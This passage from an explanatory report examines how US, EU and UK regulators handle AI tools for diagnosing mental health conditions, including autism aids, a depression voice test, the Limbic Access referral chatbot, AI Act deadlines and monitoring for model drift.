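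| Count it as negative | 477 | 64% | 85% |
| Count it as positive | 477 | 81% | 57% |

*Children aged 31 months to 7 years whose experts were certain of the diagnosis*

EarliTec published the first two rows. The third follows from EarliTec's counts and is the most relevant to a clinic that would fully assess every child with a borderline score. Such a clinic would miss fewer autistic children but would assess many children without autism.

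A borderline category is sensible for a condition without a sharp boundary and is more informative than a forced answer. However, higher accuracy after the category is introduced does not mean the software has improved.

The company defends excluding uncertain diagnoses by noting that experts were unsure about 24% of the children across its two studies, compared with 30% and 40% in two published studies. The lower rate suggests that its experts were careful, although the studies may define certainty differently. It also means that the accuracy figures might apply to an even smaller share of children in ordinary practice.

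EarliTec's summary appears to give the wrong likelihood ratio for negative results in the older children. This ratio is the share of autistic children who had a negative result divided by the share of children without autism who did, so a negative result is more reassuring the closer the ratio is to zero. The summary reports 0.18, the same as for the younger children. But by the company's own counts, 46 of 244 autistic children had a negative result, compared with 132 of 233 children without autism, which gives a ratio of 0.33. A negative result in an older child is therefore considerably less reassuring than it would be if the published ratio were correct.

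### Accuracy and patient outcomes

The studies of both products measured agreement with experts. They did not test whether children who used the software received a diagnosis sooner, started suitable treatment earlier or developed better. Earlier diagnosis is the main reason for using such a tool, and an accuracy study cannot measure it.

This is common among AI devices. A 2026 study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three had evidence on patient outcomes. The evidence for the autism aids is better than usual, because both makers recruited children prospectively and compared the software's results with diagnoses made by blinded experts.

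Accuracy can be enough evidence when a test replaces an equivalent one and clinicians already know how to act on the result, but it is weaker evidence for a new kind of test that may change who receives a diagnosis. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use Canvas Dx or their usual process and measure the time to a confirmed diagnosis. This trial would also show the effect of the "no result" answers, which the main accuracy figures leave out.

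### Has the FDA authorised AI for mental health?

In the November 2025 briefing paper, the FDA wrote that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health uses. It said the digital mental health devices it had authorised used non-AI technologies.

That seems to conflict with the FDA's records. The same paper names autism as an example of a mental illness and lists autism diagnosis aids among the authorised digital mental health devices. The decision summary for Cognoa describes a machine-learning algorithm, and the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices includes the autism aids.

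According to the FDA summary of the committee's meeting, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said more narrowly that none of the devices authorised so far involved generative AI for mental health conditions. This is consistent with the record. The briefing paper may have been meant to make the same point, but its reference to "non-AI technologies" is hard to read that way.

Another possible explanation is that the FDA regards autism aids as neurology products, since its neurology reviewers handle them. However, the regulation on computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders is in the same neurology section of the code, and the FDA counts those products as mental health devices.

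EarliTec called the EarliPoint program "artificial intelligence software" in its 2022 and 2025 submissions, but the 2026 device description uses only the word "software", although the company reports no change in the underlying technology.

The FDA has not resolved the inconsistency. Anyone who read only the briefing paper would conclude that the agency had never authorised an AI tool for diagnosing a mental disorder, and would miss its most relevant precedents.

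### Kintsugi's attempt to bring a depression test to market

Kintsugi, the voice-software company, compared its screening tool for depression and anxiety with the SCID-5, a structured clinical interview, rather than with a questionnaire. Grace Chang, its founder and chief executive, told the FDA's committee in November 2025 that the company had validated its voice measures against structured interviews in blinded trials. Kintsugi closed its commercial operations in February 2026.

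Accounts conflict on whether Kintsugi filed a De Novo request. The FDA summary of Chang's presentation on 6 November 2025 refers to an "upcoming De Novo submission", so the company had apparently not filed by then. In the closure letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang, the founder, writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". The letter gives no filing date or decision, and Chang adds that "we may not have reached the finish line ourselves", so it does not establish that the FDA cleared the software. These first-hand statements show that Kintsugi was preparing a request, but not that it filed one in the three months or so before it closed.

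Chang complained to the committee that start-ups face long regulatory cycles and do not know whether insurers will pay for their products. Chang wanted the FDA to work faster and to coordinate with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programmes. In the closure letter, Chang said the company had spent $30 million and blamed a "distressed market" and bad timing, not a decision by the FDA.

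The FDA took 211 days to decide on Cognoa's De Novo request and 161 to decide on EarliPoint's first application, both for autism aids. For the March 2026 clearance, the dates in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database are 155 days apart. These periods are short compared with the years needed to develop and test a device, but they exclude any time a company spends agreeing on a study design with the agency.

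Caution is reasonable with a test like Kintsugi's because a voice test used in routine calls would reach many people who had not sought help for depression, and false alarms could outnumber correctly detected cases. At the committee's meeting, Jay Gupta of the FDA listed inaccurate or misinterpreted results, delayed detection of a crisis and inappropriate treatment among the risks of digital diagnostics.

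The first De Novo decision also affects other companies, because if the FDA authorised a depression test on weak evidence, competitors could use it as a predicate. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the committee that the agency had already cleared digital devices on limited evidence. He also warned that companies might use an authorisation to shield themselves from people harmed by an autonomous product. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted the FDA to stop using the 510(k) route for AI mental health tools and to require randomised trials under the other two routes.

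Requiring a randomised trial would be demanding for a screening aid whose results a clinician checks, and it could leave the market to wellness products that the FDA never reviews. A reasonable minimum seems to be a large study comparing the tool's results with diagnostic interviews, in the clinics that would use it. The FDA could help smaller companies by publishing that expectation before they design their studies.

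Kintsugi's closure is not evidence that its software failed or that the FDA was too slow. The company has made its core research and technology public, so outside researchers can now test it on new patients. But neither this release nor the company's past work with the FDA would substitute for authorisation if a clinic wanted to use the model for diagnosis.

### The 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

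The FDA set out more general expectations in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance on what makers should include in a submission. It covers AI devices in every area of medicine. The main recommendations are that a company should:

- explain what the AI does, who will use it, and how its output fits into clinical work
- describe the data used to build and test the model, and keep the two sets independent
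- explain how it established the reference standard and how much uncertainty that standard contains
- report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and in relevant subgroups
- show that users can understand the output, and describe the model's limitations in the labelling
- address cybersecurity and describe any plan to monitor performance after sale.

The recommendation on the reference standard is especially relevant to psychiatry. When the standard depends on clinicians' judgement, the FDA wants to know how they reached their decisions and how much they disagreed. For a depression tool, repeat interviews with some participants would supply that information.

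The draft also suggests a "model card", a short public summary of how a model works, how the company tested it and where it may fail. This could give clinicians information that now appears only in submissions. For the autism aids, a useful card would show the share of "no result" or borderline answers next to the sensitivity and specificity.

The guidance was still a draft when Gioia Guerrieri of the FDA described it to the advisory committee in November 2025. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, whereas the special controls for autism aids are already binding.

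## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

In the European Union, the maker of medical software determines its product's risk class and, for almost every product above the lowest class, pays an independent organisation called a notified body to check its evidence before sale. No EU agency reviews medical software the way the FDA does. Great Britain runs a similar system on older rules, which let makers sell more diagnostic software on their own declaration.

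### When software is a medical device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation 2017/745, covers software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The directive it replaced did not mention prediction or prognosis, so the change makes clear that software intended to forecast psychosis is covered. As in the United States, the maker's claims matter more than the technology, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) stresses in explaining the official guidance.

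The software must also do more with data than store, archive, communicate or search it. For example, software that estimates the probability of depression from a voice recording is a device, but an electronic form that only saves a patient's answers for a therapist is not.

EU law has no equivalent to the US exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. A program that compares a psychologist's notes with the DSM-5 criteria and lists possible disorders might not need FDA review, but it would normally count as a medical device in the EU.

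### How Rule 11 sets the class

The regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. In *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) concludes that almost all mental health software that counts as a device will be at least class IIa under these rules.

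The hypothetical speech model from earlier sections, which helps nurses decide which callers to offer a diagnostic interview, would therefore be in class IIa or higher, though its exact class is debatable. Depression can end in suicide, so on a literal reading of the rule, a missed case could cause death and the tool would belong in class III, the highest class. That reading would also put much ordinary medical software in class III.

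The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states' regulators, interprets the rule in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains that the group considers both how much the information matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Class IIa therefore seems right for a tool that only helps a nurse choose whom to interview. A tool that diagnosed severe depression by itself would probably be in class IIb or III.

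### What a notified body checks

A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews its technical file, which covers the design, risk analysis, software testing, cybersecurity, usability and clinical evidence. For class IIa devices, it can review the files for only a sample of the maker's devices. If the evidence is satisfactory, it issues a certificate and the maker can apply the CE mark.

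Little of this is public, because EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. The maker of a class IIa autism aid in Europe, for example, need not publish how often its device gave no result in a study, while that figure is publicly available for the main US study of Canvas Dx.

### The three parts of clinical evaluation

The MDCG's 2020 guidance on clinical evaluation divides the evidence for medical software into three parts, each testing a different claim about the speech model.

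Valid clinical association means that the software's output has an established link with the condition. The maker could cite research showing that depressed people tend to speak more slowly and pause for longer. It should also show that tiredness or age doesn't explain the link. This is the easiest part to satisfy, but also the easiest to overrate, because a difference between groups may be too small to classify individuals.

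Technical performance means the software reliably produces the right output from its input. The maker could play the same recordings through different telephones, add background noise and shorten the clips, then measure how much the probability changes. The maker should also report how many ordinary calls are unusable.

Clinical performance means the output is clinically useful for the intended patients. For this tool, the obvious evidence is a study that compares the software's output with diagnostic interviews in people who phone primary care. The maker may be able to use existing recordings instead of recruiting new patients, if the recordings come from similar callers and have a sound reference standard. A comparison with PHQ-9 scores alone would not support a claim to detect major depression.

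The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer has to argue that the tool's benefits outweigh its risks given the current state of medicine. The notified body decides whether it agrees, so two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about the same depression tool.

### How the AI Act applies to the same tool

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by listed EU product laws, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list. Rule 11 puts the speech model in class IIa, so a notified body must assess it, which makes it high-risk. The AI Act doesn't change the device's class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out.

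For the speech model, the main duties would be:

- Data governance: the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended callers and, as far as possible, free of errors. The maker must also look for biases and address them.
- Documentation: the technical file must explain how the maker designed, trained and tested the model.
- Logging: the software must record events automatically, so that someone investigating a missed case can find out which version scored the call.
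- Human oversight: nurses must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard its answer and guard against relying on it too heavily.
- Accuracy: the instructions must state how accurate the model is and on which measures, and the software must withstand faults and cyberattacks.

The data requirement is hard to apply in psychiatry. Two clinicians often disagree about whether someone has major depression, so nobody can say which labels in the training data are errors. Interviewing some participants again would at least document the disagreement.

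Much of this overlaps with device law, which already requires risk management, software testing and clinical evidence. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced official guidance from the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board on how the two laws fit together. A maker can use one quality system, one technical file and one combined assessment for both laws, provided it meets each in full. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce the burden on makers.

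### Which deadline applies to medical devices

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and delays the duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and biometrics. The date for AI in products under EU safety laws is 2 August 2028.

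The August 2028 date applies to medical devices, including software sold without hardware. A table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices with a one-year delay from 2 August 2027. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from the industry association MedTech Europe gives the earlier deadline as August 2026, but that was the Act's general start date, not the one for products.

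Under a grace period, the duties apply to a device already on sale before the deadline only after its design changes significantly. A company could therefore have a reason to launch in early 2028 and postpone improvements, even though patients need software that improves with new data.

During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to take medical devices out of the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly. Its amendment, adopted in March 2026, would have moved them to a separate list called Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The EU would then have had to write AI requirements into device law instead. The final deal left the amendment out. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the political agreement of May 2026 settled the question.

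The question could reopen, because in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a reform of the device regulation that would make the same move to Section B. It would also relax Rule 11, so some software could drop to a lower class. Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before any of this becomes law, so manufacturers cannot safely plan on it.

### Emotion recognition

The AI Act has separate rules for systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Since February 2025 it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are legal but count as high-risk under Annex III, and anyone who uses one must tell the people it analyses that it is in use.

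These rules may apply to tools that estimate the chance of a depression diagnosis because, although depression is a disorder rather than an emotion, many such tools detect sadness or flat expression along the way. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the medical exception to therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, so an employer's system for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains banned. The speech model could therefore be lawful on a clinic's telephone line but unlawful in a company's human resources department.

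If the speech model counts as emotion recognition, it could be high-risk under Annex III as well as device law, and its maker might have to comply by December 2027. IPN notes that Annex III may include some medical devices. A tool that analyses only typed words would not count as emotion recognition, because the words alone are not biometric data.

### What counts as a device in the United Kingdom

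Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU's old directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Since May 2023 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a project on digital mental health technologies with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and products to use. The charity Wellcome funds the project.

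Under the MHRA's guidance, last updated in July 2026, mental health software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the data. These are some of the agency's examples, assuming a medical purpose.

| What the software does | Device? |
|---|---|
| Adds up a PHQ-9 score that users can easily check | No |
| Plots PHQ-9 scores and flags those unusually far above the average | Yes |
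| Gives the public a list of possible mental health conditions in order of likelihood | Yes |
| Records a consultation and suggests diagnoses the clinician cannot check | Yes |
| Monitors phone use and warns of a possible relapse | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption for easily checked calculations, makers must explain what the tool is for, its limits, how it works and how researchers validated it. They also need user studies showing that a typical person can reliably spot a wrong score without a calculator. The exemption applies only to products with the British UKCA mark, not to those with a CE mark.

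The MHRA is stricter than the FDA about medical purpose. The FDA does not enforce its rules against a symptom checklist that returns possible conditions, but the MHRA would regulate a similar tool. US wellness products may claim to help people live well with anxiety. The MHRA, however, gives a product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" as an example of one with a medical purpose, because it is for people with a diagnosed condition.

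The MHRA also considers how other people use or recommend the product. If a company calls its app a wellbeing tool but general practitioners regularly recommend it for moderate depression, the company must either comply with medical device law or make sure the recommendations stop. Use in an NHS service can itself indicate a medical purpose.

### The class of diagnostic software in Great Britain

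Under British rules, diagnostic software is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". It meets this test if it makes the diagnosis by itself, provides decisive information for one, or is sold with the claim that it performs or supports a clinician's diagnostic tasks. For software aimed at the public, even a tentative diagnosis may be enough. Most other mental health software is in class I, so the maker certifies it without outside review and registers it with the MHRA.

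A tool that reports the probability of a mental disorder is therefore in class IIa if clinicians rely on that probability to decide what to do next. To sell the tool as class I, the manufacturer must first have evidence that clinicians don't rely on it in this way, and must keep checking once it is on sale. The MHRA suggests that the software prompt clinicians to record what other information they used. This is sensible because clinicians who are short of time may rely on the probability even if the instructions describe it as only supporting information.

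The MHRA is still drafting the classification rules for a new British framework. The government has planned since 2022 to bring them closer to international principles, which would probably move some software out of class I. Many companies already face the stricter EU rules, which apply in Northern Ireland. App stores usually treat the UK as one market, so an app listed in the UK must comply with the law in Northern Ireland as well as Great Britain.

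### Limbic Access

Limbic Access is a chatbot that people use to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, England's services for anxiety and depression. It collects their details, asks about symptoms, administers questionnaires including the PHQ-9, and sends the clinician a report that includes predicted diagnoses. NICE's *Information about the technologies* reports that about 40% of these services use it, at a cost of £4.20 to £6.59 per referral.

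The class of Limbic's product has changed. *Limbic achieves UKCA mark for mental health assessment software*, published by Med-Tech News, reported its original certification as class I. *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023) reported that in January 2023 the company announced class IIa certification for a chatbot that predicts disorders with 93% accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity cannot be determined from an accuracy figure alone. Wysa's referral chatbot is in class I. It collects the same questionnaires, but NICE does not describe it as predicting diagnoses.

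*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), a study of Limbic Access, measured what happened to patients rather than diagnostic accuracy. It compared 21,568 people who referred themselves through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a telephone call or their doctor. All were patients of one provider with nine services across England.

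| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

A referral chatbot is unlikely to have doubled the recovery rate. Patients chose their referral route rather than being assigned one at random, and those who chose the chatbot had slightly milder problems. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, measured by the level of treatment each patient received, but had no demographic data on the comparison group. People willing to complete a long online referral may also be more motivated.

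The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the clinical information that the chatbot gives the assessor. About 3% of its users declined to provide that information, and 46.9% of those who finished treatment recovered, compared with 58.7% among users who did provide it and 27.4% for other routes. Only 153 of the patients who declined finished treatment, so their true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 55%. Even 39% is well above 27.4%, and the extra clinical information cannot explain that gap. Rollwage and colleagues argue that selection is an unlikely explanation because, in a related study, recovery also improved across whole services that adopted the tool. That result weakens the selection objection but does not show that the chatbot caused a difference this large.

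The shorter assessments are more believable, but they were shorter partly because the provider used the chatbot's information to book less time for simpler cases. A feature that let patients book their own assessment may also have contributed to the shorter wait. Most of the eight authors worked for Limbic, and some had developed the product.

### What NICE accepted

In July 2025, NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and Wysa's chatbot while the companies gather more evidence. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, this period lasts three years, and NICE can withdraw its support if the companies don't produce the evidence.

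NICE's *Committee discussion* lists ten sources of evidence on Limbic Access, including two large peer-reviewed studies. Most of the information on the two chatbots came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had links to those companies, and few studies had a comparison group. The committee still judged the chatbots low-risk, because a clinician assesses the patient afterwards and other referral routes remain available. The licence fee is also low enough that, even if the chatbot saved no time, a health gain worth 0.0003 of a year in full health per referral would justify it at the usual NHS threshold.

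NICE did not evaluate the predicted diagnoses. Its *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) exclude software functions that diagnose, because the service's manual requires a trained clinician to assess everyone before anyone assigns a diagnostic label. NICE's recommendation of the chatbot Limbic Access therefore does not cover its predicted diagnoses, the function most likely to have put it in class IIa. Clinical experts told the committee that the algorithms might present information selectively and lead clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. They suggested comparing the diagnoses from initial assessments with a gold-standard assessment, which would help show whether this happens.

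The MHRA has sponsored a British standard that should give developers of future digital mental health products clearer guidance on how to design the main clinical study, including the comparison group, sample, outcomes and length of follow-up. The project's web page, MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, gives early 2027 as the publication date. The project runs until autumn 2028.

### AI Airlock and the 2026 recommendations

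AI Airlock is a test programme that the MHRA launched in 2024. Companies work with regulators on real products to find out where existing rules are hard to apply to AI and what evidence would help resolve the difficulty. Taking part does not replace certification. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Newsletter June 2026* (2026) describes a joint event that the Airlock and mental health teams held in June 2026. General lessons from Airlock are not evidence about any particular depression tool.

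A larger change may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the present framework is sufficient, though people who answer such calls are not a representative sample. *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), also argues that the current rules lack clarity and safeguards, particularly in mental health.

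The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the central proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and would receive fuller authorisation once it had performed safely. The commission also recommends a public, searchable source of safety information on each device, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has not yet formally responded.

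Staged authorisation would suit a depression tool only if the supervised stage included diagnostic interviews with some of the people the tool did not flag. Otherwise a clinic could use the tool for a year without discovering most of the cases it missed.

### One tool under three systems

Suppose a company wants to sell the speech model to primary care clinics in all three markets.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
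|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Yes, it analyses a signal | Yes | Yes |
| Likely class | II, if the FDA grants a De Novo request | IIa or higher | IIa if nurses rely on the result; otherwise I |
| Who reviews it before sale? | FDA | Notified body | Approved body (the British equivalent) for IIa; nobody for I |
| Main clinical evidence | Accuracy against a reference diagnosis | Three-part clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation matched to the intended purpose |
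| Separate AI law | None at federal level | AI Act, from August 2028 | None |

Great Britain currently accepts CE-marked devices, so a company with an EU certificate could sell there without a second review. A company that started with a British class I declaration would have much more to do to enter the EU.

### Do overlapping laws add safety or only delay?

The medical technology industry wanted AI rules for devices to sit within device law. MedTech Europe welcomed the postponement it had asked for, but regrets that its members still face parallel requirements under the two laws. Its case is strongest where both laws require the same thing. For example, a notified body could already reject a speech model under device law if the model had been tested only on laboratory recordings in another language. A second legal basis for the same objection may add legal work without making the model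 safer, and small companies can least afford that work.

Others see the additional duties as worthwhile. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes the AI Act as a new layer of regulation that significantly raises expectations for safety, accountability and patient protection. The University of Cambridge's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues more broadly that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one, since much innovation depends on institutions that people trust.

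For diagnostic tools in mental health, the most useful additions are probably the logs and the explicit duty to examine training data for bias. Device law is less specific about both, and both would help explain why a tool failed a particular group of patients. The general documentation duties seem to add much less. Neither law requires a maker to measure how often clinicians agree on the diagnosis its software predicts, although for a depression tool that measurement matters more than most of the paperwork.

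Delaying a tool that has never been tested on new patients does patients little harm, and reviews of published models suggest that most have never had such a test. Delay is more harmful when a small company has good evidence and limited money. Neither side has evidence of the results yet, because the high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

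## What must be monitored after a tool is in use?

A diagnostic tool can become less accurate after it goes on sale because the patients, equipment or clinicians' diagnoses change. Researchers call this drift. A clinic can spot some drift in routine data, but it needs new diagnoses made without the tool's help to find out whether the tool still identifies the right people.

### How a tool drifts

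The FDA briefing paper for the November 2025 committee defines data drift as a change over time in the inputs to a deployed model. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. Statisticians usually reserve "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. The speech model from earlier sections could drift in at least four ways.

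The callers could change. If the practices start taking calls from a university, callers will be younger, and depression may be more or less common among them. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026), in *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, describe a shift of this kind at a Turkish hospital. They built models on 447 child psychiatry referrals from 2013 to 2019 and applied them unchanged to 209 from 2022 to 2025, when a different mix of departments was referring patients. Two of the six models barely beat chance in the later period, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.59. The study is small, though, and some of the models may have been weak from the start. The models also predicted psychiatrists' decisions, such as ordering more assessment, rather than diagnoses.

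Changes to equipment or software could affect a tool's results. For example, if an app update trims silences from recordings to save data, a model that relies on long pauses would flag fewer people, and the clinic might mistake the drop for a real improvement.

Diagnostic criteria could change after a tool is in use. Until 2013, the DSM excluded most people bereaved within the previous two months from a diagnosis of major depression. The DSM-5 dropped that exclusion, so a model trained on older diagnoses could miss bereaved people whom clinicians now diagnose. Coding changes can also make a model less accurate. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* followed a model for heart failure and stroke, trained on records up to 2013. Its AUC declined gradually and then dropped quickly between October and December 2015, when US hospitals switched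 from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes.

Finally, clinicians could change their diagnoses because of the tool. Suppose it flags 100 callers, and clinicians working without it would diagnose 60 of them. If clinicians trust the tool and diagnose 20 more of them, its positive predictive value appears to rise from 60% to 80% even though the tool has not improved. If a company then retrained the model on those diagnoses, the model would learn to repeat its mistakes.

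### Measured cases

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured drift directly. Using a 2015 survey of US school students, they built a score to estimate who had attempted suicide in the past year from 14 answers, such as whether a student had been bullied or felt hopeless. They then applied the unchanged score to four later surveys. Across the five surveys, 68,682 students answered the question about attempts.

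The score ranked students about equally well throughout, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed this. Changes in the survey may explain part of the drift, because the response rate fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023 and tablets replaced paper forms. The score is a research tool and is not in clinical use.

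Ma and Jia's team also compared ways to repair the score. The simplest, intercept recalibration, adds one constant to every prediction on the log-odds scale. Subtracting 0.5 turns a 20% risk into 13% and a 50% risk into 38%, without changing anyone's rank. With 1,000 new answers, this method met the researchers' calibration target in 76% to 88% of repeated tests, depending on the survey. Refitting the whole model with only 250 answers lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Roughly 25 of those 250 students would have reported an attempt, far too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 predictors.

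A clinic that finds drift should therefore not assume that retraining will fix it. It should also consider the work involved, because the survey asked every student about suicide attempts, whereas a clinic would have to arrange 1,000 diagnostic interviews to learn as much about depression.

Drift is not inevitable. One large study of a suicide-risk model based on health records, summarised by Ma and colleagues, found that discrimination and calibration stayed stable across about 13.1 million later visits and that rebuilding the model every year brought no consistent benefit. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* found poor calibration soon after launch. Its researchers had expected this because they trained the model on an enriched sample, and they corrected the probabilities using outcomes from June to October. The poor calibration was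 present from the start, so it was not drift, but the same monitoring would detect both.

Two models in the same service can also deteriorate in different ways. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, a model that predicted who would finish treatment ranked later patients about as well as before but overestimated how many would finish. The model that predicted early dropout became worse at ranking patients, and its probabilities were hardly more accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

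### Routine checks

No single measurement catches every kind of drift. These are the checks a clinic could run on the speech model.

| Check | What the team tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recording length, noise, type of phone, callers' ages, software version | A change in how speech relates to depression |
| No result | Share of recordings the software rejects | Errors in the recordings it accepts |
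| Flag rate | Share of callers flagged each month | Errors that cancel out |
| Overrides | How often nurses disregard the result | Errors that nurses also make |
| Calibration | Predicted risk against later diagnoses | Recent faults, because diagnoses arrive late |
| Subgroups | All of the above by age, sex and language | Changes in very small groups |

According to the FDA briefing paper, the FDA's advisory committee suggested several of these in 2024, including automatically comparing local data with the training data and counting how often professionals correct the device.

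Any of these figures will vary from month to month by chance, so the team needs control limits, a range outside which it investigates. A common choice for a proportion is:

Limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

p is the usual rate and n is the number of callers in the month. If the model usually flags 12% of 1,000 callers, the limits are about 9% and 15%. The monthly rate would fall outside them by chance alone in about one month in 370. Limits based on two standard errors instead of three would detect a change sooner, but a team watching ten independent charts would get at least one false alarm in nearly 40% of months.

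At a small clinic with 100 callers a month, the limits widen to 2% and 22%, so the flag rate could nearly double without setting off an alarm. The same is true of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of a larger clinic's callers. The team can combine several months of data, but it will then take longer to notice a fault.

### A flag rate that rises from 12% to 18%

Suppose the clinic uses the speech model at a strict threshold, where its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 96%, and that 12% of callers have depression. The model would then flag about 12% of all callers. One month it flags 18% of 1,000 callers, which is well outside the control limits.

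The increase has two simple explanations. Depression may have become more common, perhaps after a large local employer closed, or the model may be flagging more people who are well. To cause the whole increase on its own, depression would have to rise from 12% to 21% of callers, or specificity would have to fall from 96% to 89%.

| Per 1,000 callers | Before | Sicker population | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
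| Have depression | 120 | 212 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 84 | 148 | 84 |
| Wrongly flagged | 35 | 32 | 96 |
| Total flagged | 119 | 180 | 180 |
| Share of flagged callers with depression | 71% | 82% | 47% |

The team should start with the simplest checks, such as running a stored set of old recordings through the current software. If the scores differ from last month's, someone has changed the software. If they don't, the team can play the same recordings through the clinic's telephone line to see whether the line is altering them. It can also compare practices. If the tool's scores rose only at the three practices that replaced their phones, the equipment is probably the cause. If they rose everywhere and PHQ-9 scores rose too, the change is probably in the callers.

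If the cause is still unclear, the team needs diagnoses. It could pick 50 flagged callers at random and have interviewers who don't know the model's results assess them. Mixing in some unflagged callers would keep the interviewers from guessing who was flagged. If the population is sicker, about 41 of the 50 should have depression, compared with about 23 if the model is faulty. Chance would rarely move either number by more than seven, so 50 interviews can separate the two explanations. A result near 32 would suggest that both explanations are partly true.

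Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether nurses keep using the model. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who can take it offline. In this example, leaving the model on for a few weeks is defensible, since the worst case is about 61 unnecessary interviews per 1,000 callers. A suspected fall in sensitivity would be a stronger reason to stop using it.

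### Late, missing and uncertain diagnoses

That fall in sensitivity is also much harder to detect. If sensitivity dropped from 70% to 50%, the clinic would miss 60 depressed callers in every 1,000 instead of 36, but the flag rate would fall only from 12% to 9.5%, which is still inside the control limits.

The clinic will usually interview only the callers the model flags. It could also interview a random sample of the others, but depression is rare among them. The drop in sensitivity would raise the share of unflagged callers with depression from 4% to less than 7%, and the clinic would need about 550 interviews for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is around ten interviews a week for a year, which a large service might manage but a single practice could not.

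Diagnoses also arrive late. If it takes three months for a caller to be assessed and the result to reach the team, the team won't have all the diagnoses for calls made between January and March until the end of June. Results from input checks and flag rates are available within days, so the team needs them even though they measure accuracy only indirectly.

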